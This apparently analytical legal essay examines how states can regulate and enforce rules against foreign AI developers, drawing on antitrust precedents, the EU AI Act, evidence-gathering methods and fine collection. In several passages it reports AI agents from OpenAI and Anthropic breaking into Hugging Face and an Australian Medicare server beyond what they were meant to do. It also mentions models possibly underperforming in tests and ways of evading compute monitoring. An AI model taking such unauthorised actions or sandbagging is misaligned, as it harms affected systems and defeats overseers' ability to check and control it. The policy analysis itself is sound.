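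*United States v. Alcoa* (1945) extended the idea to economic harm. A Canadian company had joined European producers in a cartel, run through a Swiss company, that limited how much aluminium each could sell. None of the members was American. Judge Learned Hand held that US antitrust law covered the cartel if its members intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. Once the government had proved intent, the Canadian company had to prove that the cartel had not affected imports.

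Foreign governments objected for decades to the US applying its law abroad, and some American judges began to weigh other countries' interests before doing so. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court left less room for this. London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had agreed not to cover certain American policies, and British law allowed the agreement. By five votes to four, the Court held that US law applied because the reinsurers had meant to produce a substantial effect in the United States and had produced one. It saw no conflict between the two countries' laws, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do what American law forbade. On this reasoning, a developer gains little by showing that its home state permits the release of untested models, because a state with no AI rules does not require developers to skip testing.

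*Empagran* (2004) limited the principle. Vitamin manufacturers had fixed prices worldwide, and buyers from countries including Ukraine and Ecuador sued them in the United States. A 1982 statute allows such suits only if the conduct had a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce and that effect gives rise to the claim. The Supreme Court held that the statute excludes claims by foreign buyers whose losses were independent of the harm in America. By analogy, a state could punish a foreign developer for damage its model did within that state, but not for separate damage in other countries.

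European courts were slower to adopt the principle. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers from Finland, Canada, the United States and elsewhere had coordinated the prices they charged European buyers. The European Court of Justice held that European competition law applied because the producers had carried out their agreement by selling in Europe, regardless of where they had made it. The court avoided the word "effects", and its rule would not have covered a firm that sold nothing in Europe.

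*Gencor* (1999) concerned a merger of platinum businesses in South Africa. South Africa's competition authority had raised no objection, but the European Commission blocked the deal. The Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, upheld the decision and ruled that the EU may apply its merger law where an "immediate and substantial" effect in Europe is foreseeable. No customer had yet paid a higher price, but the Court reasoned that the merger would immediately change the market in a way that made later abuse possible and profitable.

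In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice endorsed the test of immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects. The Commission had fined the American chipmaker Intel partly for arrangements with the Chinese computer manufacturer Lenovo over chips for delivery in China. The Court held that the Commission could rely on probable effects and judge Intel's strategy as a whole rather than each arrangement separately. It sent the case back to the lower court on a different point.

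### When a statute does not mention foreign conduct

A legislature may have a valid ground for regulating conduct abroad and not use it. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued under the main US securities-fraud provision, partly because the alleged deception began at a Florida subsidiary. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that the provision covers only transactions in securities listed on American exchanges and US transactions in other securities. It also discarded the test lower courts had used for decades, which was based on conduct and effects in the United States.

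*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out two steps for applying the presumption that US statutes do not reach conduct abroad. A court first asks whether Congress clearly extended the statute abroad. If not, it asks whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States. The European Community and 26 member states had accused a tobacco company of taking part in an international money-laundering scheme. The Court held that the US racketeering statute covers some foreign conduct because several of the offences it lists expressly apply abroad. However, private claimants must show an injury in the United States. Antitrust is an exception to the presumption, since courts settled the Sherman Act's reach long ago. A new federal ban on "releasing an untested model" would probably apply only within the United States unless Congress wrote otherwise.

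### What Article 2 of the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act expressly covers anyone who places a general-purpose model or an AI system on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. Placing on the market means making the product available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Freshfields lists the European Commission's examples, which include mobile apps, cloud services and public repositories. A laboratory that uploads its weights to a public hub as part of its business can therefore be covered even if it charges nothing. According to Arab 48's Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, and Chinese companies were among those that received information requests from the Commission that August.

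The Act also covers providers and users outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a Berlin employer sends job applications to a contractor in state B, whose AI software ranks the candidates, and the contractor sends back the list. The software runs outside the EU, but the employer uses its output in Berlin. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a similar outsourcing arrangement as its example and says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention of the Act.

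The recital, however, covers only output that is *intended* to be used in the EU, whereas Article 2 applies to output that *is* used there. The difference matters to a provider whose customer forwards results to Europe without telling the provider. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. National Law Review's *Extraterritorial Scope of the EU AI Act* (2026) advises companies to use contracts to restrict the sharing of outputs in the EU. Such a clause would be good evidence of what the provider intended, though it may not help if the court follows the article's literal words.

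The Act's reach is narrower than Holland & Knight (2026) suggest when they describe it as regulating AI systems by the location of their impacts. Article 2 does not cover harm that reaches Europe without any sale, use or output there. The output rule applies to AI systems and does not mention models, while the duties on systemic risk fall on model providers. A foreign developer therefore owes those duties only if its model counts as placed on the EU market. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which exempts many state-backed projects.

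### Models that stay inside the company

The question of whether the Act covers a model used only by its own developer became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. She warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act. The law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider* (GPAI is general-purpose AI) starts from the opposite position, that the Act generally does not apply to purely internal use.

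*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the case that the Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A Californian developer that lets its engineers in Dublin use an unreleased coding agent has arguably done this. The developer may also count as a user located in the EU. If the agent runs only in California but the Dublin office works with its results, the output rule may apply.

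These arguments concern AI systems, and Article 2 covers a general-purpose model only once it is on the market. Pistillo argues that internal use can meet this condition, citing Recital 97, which states that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model usually has to be part of such a system to do useful work inside a company, because it needs tools, permissions and access to files.

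But Recital 97 also contains the best argument against Pistillo, which he quotes only in a footnote. Under the recital, a developer that uses its own model only for in-house work should be free of the duties on models, as long as that work is not "essential" to what it offers customers and does not affect people's rights. Weil relies on the same two conditions. Much depends on what "essential" means. One of Pistillo's examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that improved the company's data centres, its chip design and the training of the language models on which the agent runs. Google could presumably have sold those models without it, so a court that reads the word narrowly might call the agent useful but not essential. It would be harder to say the same of an internal agent that wrote most of a product's code. A model that breaks into outsiders' computers may also affect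 people's rights, and would then lose the exception however the court reads "essential".

Developers could also rely on the Act's exemption for models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Applied to AI, the distinction would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, but not an agent that makes the next commercial model faster to train. He admits that scale is a doubtful test, since CERN, the particle physics laboratory, does pure science on an enormous scale.

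A further exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when staff start using the system for their work. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab 48 reports. Her statement supports applying the rules to internal use of a model that the developer later sells, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so an internal version of a public model may be covered too. Neither point settles whether the rules cover a separately trained model that never leaves the company, which Pistillo calls an open question.

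All his arguments still depend on some link to the EU, such as staff there who use the model or its results. A developer that kept the model and its results away from its European offices would probably remain outside the Act.

### The Medicare portal

During an internal test in June 2026, an OpenAI agent ran instructions on a foreign government's server. OpenAI had asked the agent, which had fewer safeguards than the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute and turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent sent the instructions through the server's public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program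 files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes what it calls possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs.

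Australia's strongest basis for jurisdiction is territorial. Assuming the portal's server was in Australia, the intrusion was completed there, even if every OpenAI employee involved was in California. The United States can hardly object in principle, because both countries are parties to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, whose official commentary accepts that a state has jurisdiction when the attacked computer is in its territory. Australia's Criminal Code also extends its computer offences to conduct that occurs wholly abroad but has a result in Australia, although the Attorney-General must consent before prosecutors charge a foreign company over such conduct.

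The protective ground for jurisdiction looks weak. The target was a government system, but nobody aimed the agent at Australia's security, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor". The nationality ground would apply only if an Australian had taken part, and the universal ground does not cover computer intrusion.

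The effects principle is more useful for addressing OpenAI's delay. The company's silence between August and September was an omission in California, but it left a server in Australia exposed. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents and plans an AI safety law in 2027. The effects principle would support applying a reporting duty to foreign developers, and OpenAI has said it would welcome such a duty.

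Jurisdiction is probably easier to establish than guilt. The Australian government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*. The basic Australian offence requires a person to gain access intentionally, knowing that it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI says its models acted in ways it did not intend. A court can attribute knowledge to a company whose culture tolerated an offence, but the drafters of that rule had human employees in mind.

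Parliament's joint select committee on AI held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The committee could not make Altman come. It can summon people in Australia, and Parliament can fine or imprison those who refuse, but a summons has no force in California. Once Kwon was in Sydney, the committee could probably have ordered him to answer questions, but it could not have sent anyone to collect the agent's logs from OpenAI's offices.

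Kwon apologised and said the company should have told those affected much sooner. Australian law prevents prosecutors from relying in court on the truth of what a witness tells Parliament, so his admissions cannot help to prove an offence. That protection does not cover OpenAI's September email. The committee cannot fine OpenAI for the breach, and its recommendations are not binding.

Parliament had more success with its own government. In November, after a senator's request, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which confirmed that OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Most of what is known about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

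### Whether a risk counts as an effect

The agent at least left a file on an Australian server, but a state may want to act when nothing has happened on its territory at all. Suppose a laboratory in state B has no customers, staff or money in state A. It is training a model that might help someone engineer a pandemic, and A wants the laboratory to test it first. If the chance of a pandemic is one in a thousand each year and a pandemic would kill a million people in A, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. That would easily justify regulation at home, but in 999 years out of 1,000, A could not point to any effect on its territory.

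Some authority supports treating the risk itself as an effect. *Gencor* allowed the EU to act against a merger before it had hurt any customer, because the merger would create the conditions for later harm. *Intel* treated probable effects as sufficient. Criminal courts have gone further where people intend the harm. In *Liangsiriprasert v. United States* (1990), the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court, held that Hong Kong could try a conspiracy formed abroad to commit a crime there, even if nobody had yet acted on it in Hong Kong. There is also a practical argument that law that applies only after a catastrophe comes too late to protect anyone, and that no laboratory could pay for the damage.

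The UN's International Law Commission took a similar view of risk in its 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders. These cover hazardous activities such as running chemical plants, and define the relevant risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A dangerous AI model could fit that definition well. But the articles place the duty to prevent harm on the state where the activity takes place, and do not give its neighbours a right to make rules for the operator.

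The cases also help A less than they first seem to. A harm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is foreseeable, but not probable in the sense *Intel* required. Judge Hand assumed in *Alcoa* that American law did not cover an agreement that had no actual effect on trade. The conspirators in the Hong Kong case wanted the crime to happen, whereas the laboratory presumably does not want a pandemic. That lack of intent also weakens the protective ground, which covers conduct directed against the state. The effect is also less immediate because someone else would have to obtain the model, make a pathogen and release it.

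Opponents can add that the argument has no natural limit. A pandemic could reach every country, so every country could regulate every advanced laboratory, and their rules might conflict. The same reasoning would let foreign governments regulate virology laboratories and nuclear power stations. Nobody can measure the one-in-a-thousand figure, so a government that wanted to hold back a foreign competitor could choose a number that suited it.

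The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in a dispute over a nuclear power station. The Austrian province of Upper Austria owned farmland about 60 kilometres from the Czech plant at Temelín. It asked an Austrian court for an order against the operator, ČEZ, because of the danger of radiation. Austrian law protected plants with Austrian licences from such orders but gave no weight to a Czech licence. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that this was unlawful discrimination because Austria treated a plant licensed by another member state worse than its own. The court did not hold that Austria had no legitimate interest in risks from abroad.

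The judgment rests on the treaty that governs nuclear energy in the EU, so it is only an analogy elsewhere. Still, it suggests that A's claim is stronger against a laboratory that no authority has licensed or inspected, because A then has no foreign decision to respect. Test results showing a specific dangerous capability would also support A's claim better than a general estimate of catastrophe, and A would have to impose the same tests on its own laboratories. Even then, a court following the existing cases would probably decide that risk alone is not enough. States could change that through practice, as they did with economic effects after *Alcoa*, if enough of them made such laws and the others accepted them.

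In the meantime, a safer course for State A is to forbid its own citizens to work on untested models abroad and companies on its territory to supply the laboratory. Those rules rest on nationality and territory, so State A does not have to prove that a risk counts as an effect.

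## Getting proof without a local inspector

A state with a valid ground for regulating a foreign laboratory still has to prove who acted, what they did, and which promise or law the act breached. The evidence about the Hugging Face break-in came from the two companies involved. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own. This evidence did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a rule, because that depends on the disputed reach of the AI Act.

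The table ranks the main sources of evidence by whose help the enforcer needs.

| Who has to cooperate | Evidence | What an enforcer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in authority | Tests of a released model, satellite images, victims' logs, whistleblowers | What the model can do, and roughly how much computing power a site has |
| A supplier | Cloud records, chip location checks | Who rented chips, for how long, and roughly where chips are |
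| The target | Documents, access for evaluators | Which tests the developer ran and what it found |
| The host state | Inspectors and monitoring equipment in data centres | Whether large training runs on its territory follow the rules |

### Testing a released model

Foreign governments can test a model that its developer sells or publishes. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model, by 27 July. The two agencies published their results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

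One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The early stages include reproducing a crash, and the last is running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the leading models reached for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

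The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. TechInformed points out that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

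The agencies called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, note that the comparison is therefore not with the models customers use. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The sample was also small, and one success in ten attempts is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. AISI planned to run its wider tests once the weights were public.

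The most useful finding for an enforcer is that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. If Moonshot had promised that the model would refuse such requests, the test would be good evidence of a breach. But the agencies could not learn from the test how much computing power Moonshot had used in training, whether the company had tested the model before release, or what its staff did with other models. The result may also apply only to the version that Moonshot was hosting that week.

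Published weights solve this last problem, because the tester has a fixed copy. But they also make a good result less reassuring, because CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however well those resist hostile prompts. A low score on a dangerous task is also weak evidence of safety, since the tester may have missed the right method or the developer may have trained the model to underperform in tests.

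GLM-5.2 shows why it is hard to link a test result to a promise. Its developer, Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its former name, Zhipu AI. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment about three weeks after the model's release and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Signatories set their own limits, so this breaches the pledge only if the model exceeded a limit Z.ai had set.

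Developers' own publications can help prove what they knew. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Moonshot's release notes, which warn that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for a user when something is ambiguous. If such a decision caused an accident, Moonshot could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it.

### Satellite images, power use and insiders

Satellite images can reveal a new data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that infrared images can pick up the heat from an undeclared site. An estimate of the site's electricity use then gives a rough limit on its computing power.

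A site that draws 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, the site could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 40 days.

This calculation shows only what the site could do, because climate simulations and financial modelling can draw similar amounts of power to AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies such work as AI training. Satellite images and power estimates are therefore better for choosing which sites to ask about than for proving a breach.

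Chip manufacturers and distributors can likewise use their sales records to tell the enforcer how many chips the first buyer took, but the buyer may resell them, and smuggled chips disappear from the records. Ansari observes that American export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either.

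Employees may know about things that satellites can't detect, such as a failed safety test or an unreleased model. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the European AI Office has opened a whistleblowing tool, a separate complaints tool and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. According to Mondaq, these companies have a legal right to complain, and a well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry.

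The EU can protect an employee in Dublin from retaliation, but it can do little for an engineer in an unregulated jurisdiction whose employer sues them for revealing trade secrets. An insider may also be mistaken or hold a grudge. The safest use of a tip is to decide which documents to demand.

### Cloud records and chip location

Cloud providers already record which chips a customer rents, how long they run and how much data passes between them, mainly for billing and fraud detection. Ansari thinks this information can be used for monitoring today. A provider could count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code.

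Software can also estimate whether a customer is training an AI model. Classifiers based on power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even that accuracy could still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. A developer with its own data centre avoids this monitoring.

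A chip's manufacturer can check roughly where the chip is by timing its answer to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer takes *t* milliseconds to come back, the signal has made the journey twice, so the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most:

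*d* = 300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t* kilometres

Suppose the manufacturer sold a chip to a customer in Singapore, and the chip answers a server there in 4 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the likely limit is 400 kilometres, but a cautious enforcer would use 600 in case the owner has a faster radio link.

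The check can prove that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. Network congestion can delay a reply, so one that takes 60 milliseconds might come from Beijing or from the building next door. A rule based on this method would have to require the owner to produce a fast reply, and would have to treat repeated failure as a reason to investigate.

It is also too coarse to show which side of a border a chip is on. Kuala Lumpur is well inside the 600-kilometre circle around Singapore. Anyone who extracts the secret key could put it in a device near the server and use that device to answer for a chip that has moved. A customer in another country may also rent a chip in Singapore over the internet. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software, which does not help with customers who refuse to install it.

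### Asking the developer

Usually only the developer can say which tests it ran before release and what it did about the results. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to ask for this information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq dates them to Saturday 29 August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, posted about the requests that weekend, which may explain the later date.

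More than thirty companies received requests. Virkkunen said that about ten, those with the most advanced models, had to answer questions about safety, and about twenty about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, quotes her confirming that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission also sent instructions on how to conduct an outside evaluation.

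Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request. The Act's record-keeping duties make some breaches much easier to prove. For example, a developer of a model with systemic risk must assess that risk, and if it has no assessment to send, the Commission can prove the breach without finding out what happened inside the laboratory.

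If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is fewer than four people for each developer that received safety questions.

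A developer that stays silent risks a fine as well as an evaluation. However, Mätzler reports that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the separate rules for certain AI systems don't require a company to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes no such exception for model developers, but a silent developer might argue that they have one too. The Commission could reduce doubt about the duty to answer by repeating the request as a formal decision.

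Where there is a duty to answer an enforcer's request, failing to answer is a breach that is easy to prove, even though it does not show that the model is dangerous. The enforcer needs only the request and evidence that the deadline passed without a reply.

A developer might also claim that the Commission has no right to ask about a particular incident. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts of their agents' break-ins insufficient. A Commission official responded to the argument that the Act exempts testing before release by saying that it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx found no ruling that either company had broken the Act, and on 24 November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning them.

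Articles 91 and 92 do not give officials a right to enter a developer's offices. The AI Office has gained powers to inspect premises and interview people in cases about certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. It would need American consent to use these powers in San Francisco.

### How the United States inspects foreign drug plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had to inspect factories that it has no power to enter, because much of the medicine Americans take is made in India, China and Europe. Its inspectors need the owner's agreement to visit and the host government's permission to enter the country. Under a 2012 law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the plant's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The FDA can stop adulterated drugs at the border, so it does not have to prove that anything is wrong with the medicine.

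Relying on consent has weakened these inspections. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that the FDA often announced foreign visits up to twelve weeks ahead and sometimes relied on translators supplied by the plant. That much notice can give a factory time to hide problems. In 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

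Inspectors also need to know where to look. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former employee of the Indian drug company Ranbaxy, told the FDA that the company had invented test data. In 2008 the agency blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs made at two plants. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Investigators knew which records to distrust because of Thakur's tip, and the FDA could act because it controls drug imports.

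An AI regulator could copy the rule on refused inspections by requiring any developer that wants to sell in its market to admit evaluators. A developer that refused would lose those sales, even if its host state had no AI authority. The rule would have little effect on a developer that does not want to sell there. The evaluators would also need to see more than the finished model, just as an FDA inspector examines the factory and its records as well as the pills.

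### Verifying an agreement between states

A willing host state can give outsiders access that no supplier or developer could arrange alone. It can let foreign inspectors into every large data centre on its territory and require owners to install monitoring equipment. It does not need its own AI regulator to do this, but it does need enough authority to make the owners comply.

The most detailed study of how this might work is *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It examines how easily states could check each other's compliance with several kinds of agreement. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues think this would be possible after five years of serious effort. The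 researchers expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify, because no military wants to reveal how its weapons work.

Under the proposal for data centres, states would install special-purpose equipment there to gather evidence about the computations being run. They would also build a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where they could check that evidence without exposing secrets. For example, the equipment might store an encrypted record of a training run, and the shared centre might repeat a small part of the run to check whether the record was accurate. The inspecting state would learn whether the run followed the rules without getting a copy of the model.

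Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

A plan that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But the paper assumes that the host state is willing to take part, and an outside enforcer most often lacks such a host. According to the paper, satellites and spying cannot reliably reveal the details of another state's computations. Its five-year estimate also assumes serious effort, so the period begins only when governments commit the money and staff.

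Ansari is less optimistic about the hardware. He finds that the tools most useful for checking a treaty are also the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Equipment added to existing data centres might be ready sooner, because it would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

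Any meter can be defeated, but Ansari argues that meters do not have to be tamper-proof. He suggests the standard used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose seals on nuclear equipment are meant to reveal tampering. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to demand an explanation, though it does not prove that a state has cheated.

### Small sites and unreleased models

Scattered computing is hard to detect because each part looks ordinary. A developer that needs 10²⁵ operations could buy a tenth from each of ten cloud providers in different countries. Each provider would see a job of 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold, and would have no reason to report it unless the providers compared records. Splitting the work takes time and money, but if Harack and colleagues' first assumption is right, not enough to stop a determined developer.

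Training also accounts for only part of a model's danger. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that a developer can get better results from a smaller model by letting it compute for longer on each answer or try many times. In his example, an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ with this method. Developers can also compress some models to run on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can observe them. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and found none adequate against a government with strong technical skills that runs the model itself.

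Outside testers can't buy or download an unreleased model. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, which no foreign regulator could have done without the company's records. If a laboratory owns its chips, sells nothing and keeps its models off the internet, an outside enforcer may have little evidence beyond the site's power use and whatever an employee is willing to disclose.

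## Making an order bite on a target with no local assets

A state that has proved a breach and fined the developer can collect from any assets within its reach. If there are none, it has to ask a court abroad, which will generally refuse to collect a foreign fine or tax.

### The rule against collecting foreign fines

In *The Antelope* (1825), US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Most American states have since passed statutes that make foreign money judgments easier to enforce, but they exclude taxes, fines and other penalties. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which the EU and the UK have joined, covers only civil and commercial matters.

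Judges have defended the rule in several ways. One argument is that a fine is an exercise of a government's power over its subjects, so a court that collected a foreign fine would be letting another government use that power in the court's own country, much as if it had admitted foreign police. A weaker argument is that the judge would have to decide whether the foreign law was acceptable, and a refusal might offend the other government. Courts already reject some foreign judgments in private disputes on public policy grounds without causing a diplomatic crisis. A more persuasive argument is that governments can agree by treaty to collect each other's fines, and can choose which countries and offences to include.

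EU members collect many of one another's fines under a 2005 law, and some tax treaties provide for help collecting taxes across borders. A jurisdiction that doesn't regulate AI is unlikely to sign a similar treaty for AI fines, because it has none of its own for other countries to collect.

The rule also does not cover compensation. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a New York statute had made a company director personally liable for the company's debts because he signed a false certificate. The US Supreme Court held that the resulting judgment was not penal, since the money went to a creditor rather than the state. Governments can sometimes use this exception too. In *United States v. Ivey* (1995), an Ontario court ordered Canadian defendants to repay what the US government had spent on cleaning up a waste site in Michigan.

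An AI law could let the government recover the cost of responding to an incident, such as checking and repairing the systems that an AI agent had entered. A foreign court is more likely to enforce that claim than a fine. But the claim arises only after someone has spent money on an incident, so it would not help against a developer that skipped a required test but caused no incident.

### Clearview AI

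Clearview AI, an American company, has avoided paying European fines for years. It collects pictures of faces from websites and social media, and claims to have more than 60 billion. A customer uploads a photograph of someone, and the software finds other pictures of that person and the pages they came from. Most of its customers are police forces and other government agencies.

European regulators found that this violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, reports that Clearview ignored these decisions and did not challenge them. The company has no establishment in the EU and has not paid, noyb says in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal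 complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

Regulators had trouble even delivering their decisions. The GDPR requires a company in Clearview's position to appoint an EU representative who can receive official documents. Vlačihová's Czech news article *60 miliard tváří* reports that Clearview never did, and that the Greek regulator failed to serve its decision. In April 2025, three years after Italy fined Clearview, a member of the Italian data protection authority said he was working with American officials to notify the company of the fine, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*.

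Clearview has fought the case only in Britain. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's clients were foreign governments and their contractors doing police and national security work, which the law did not cover.

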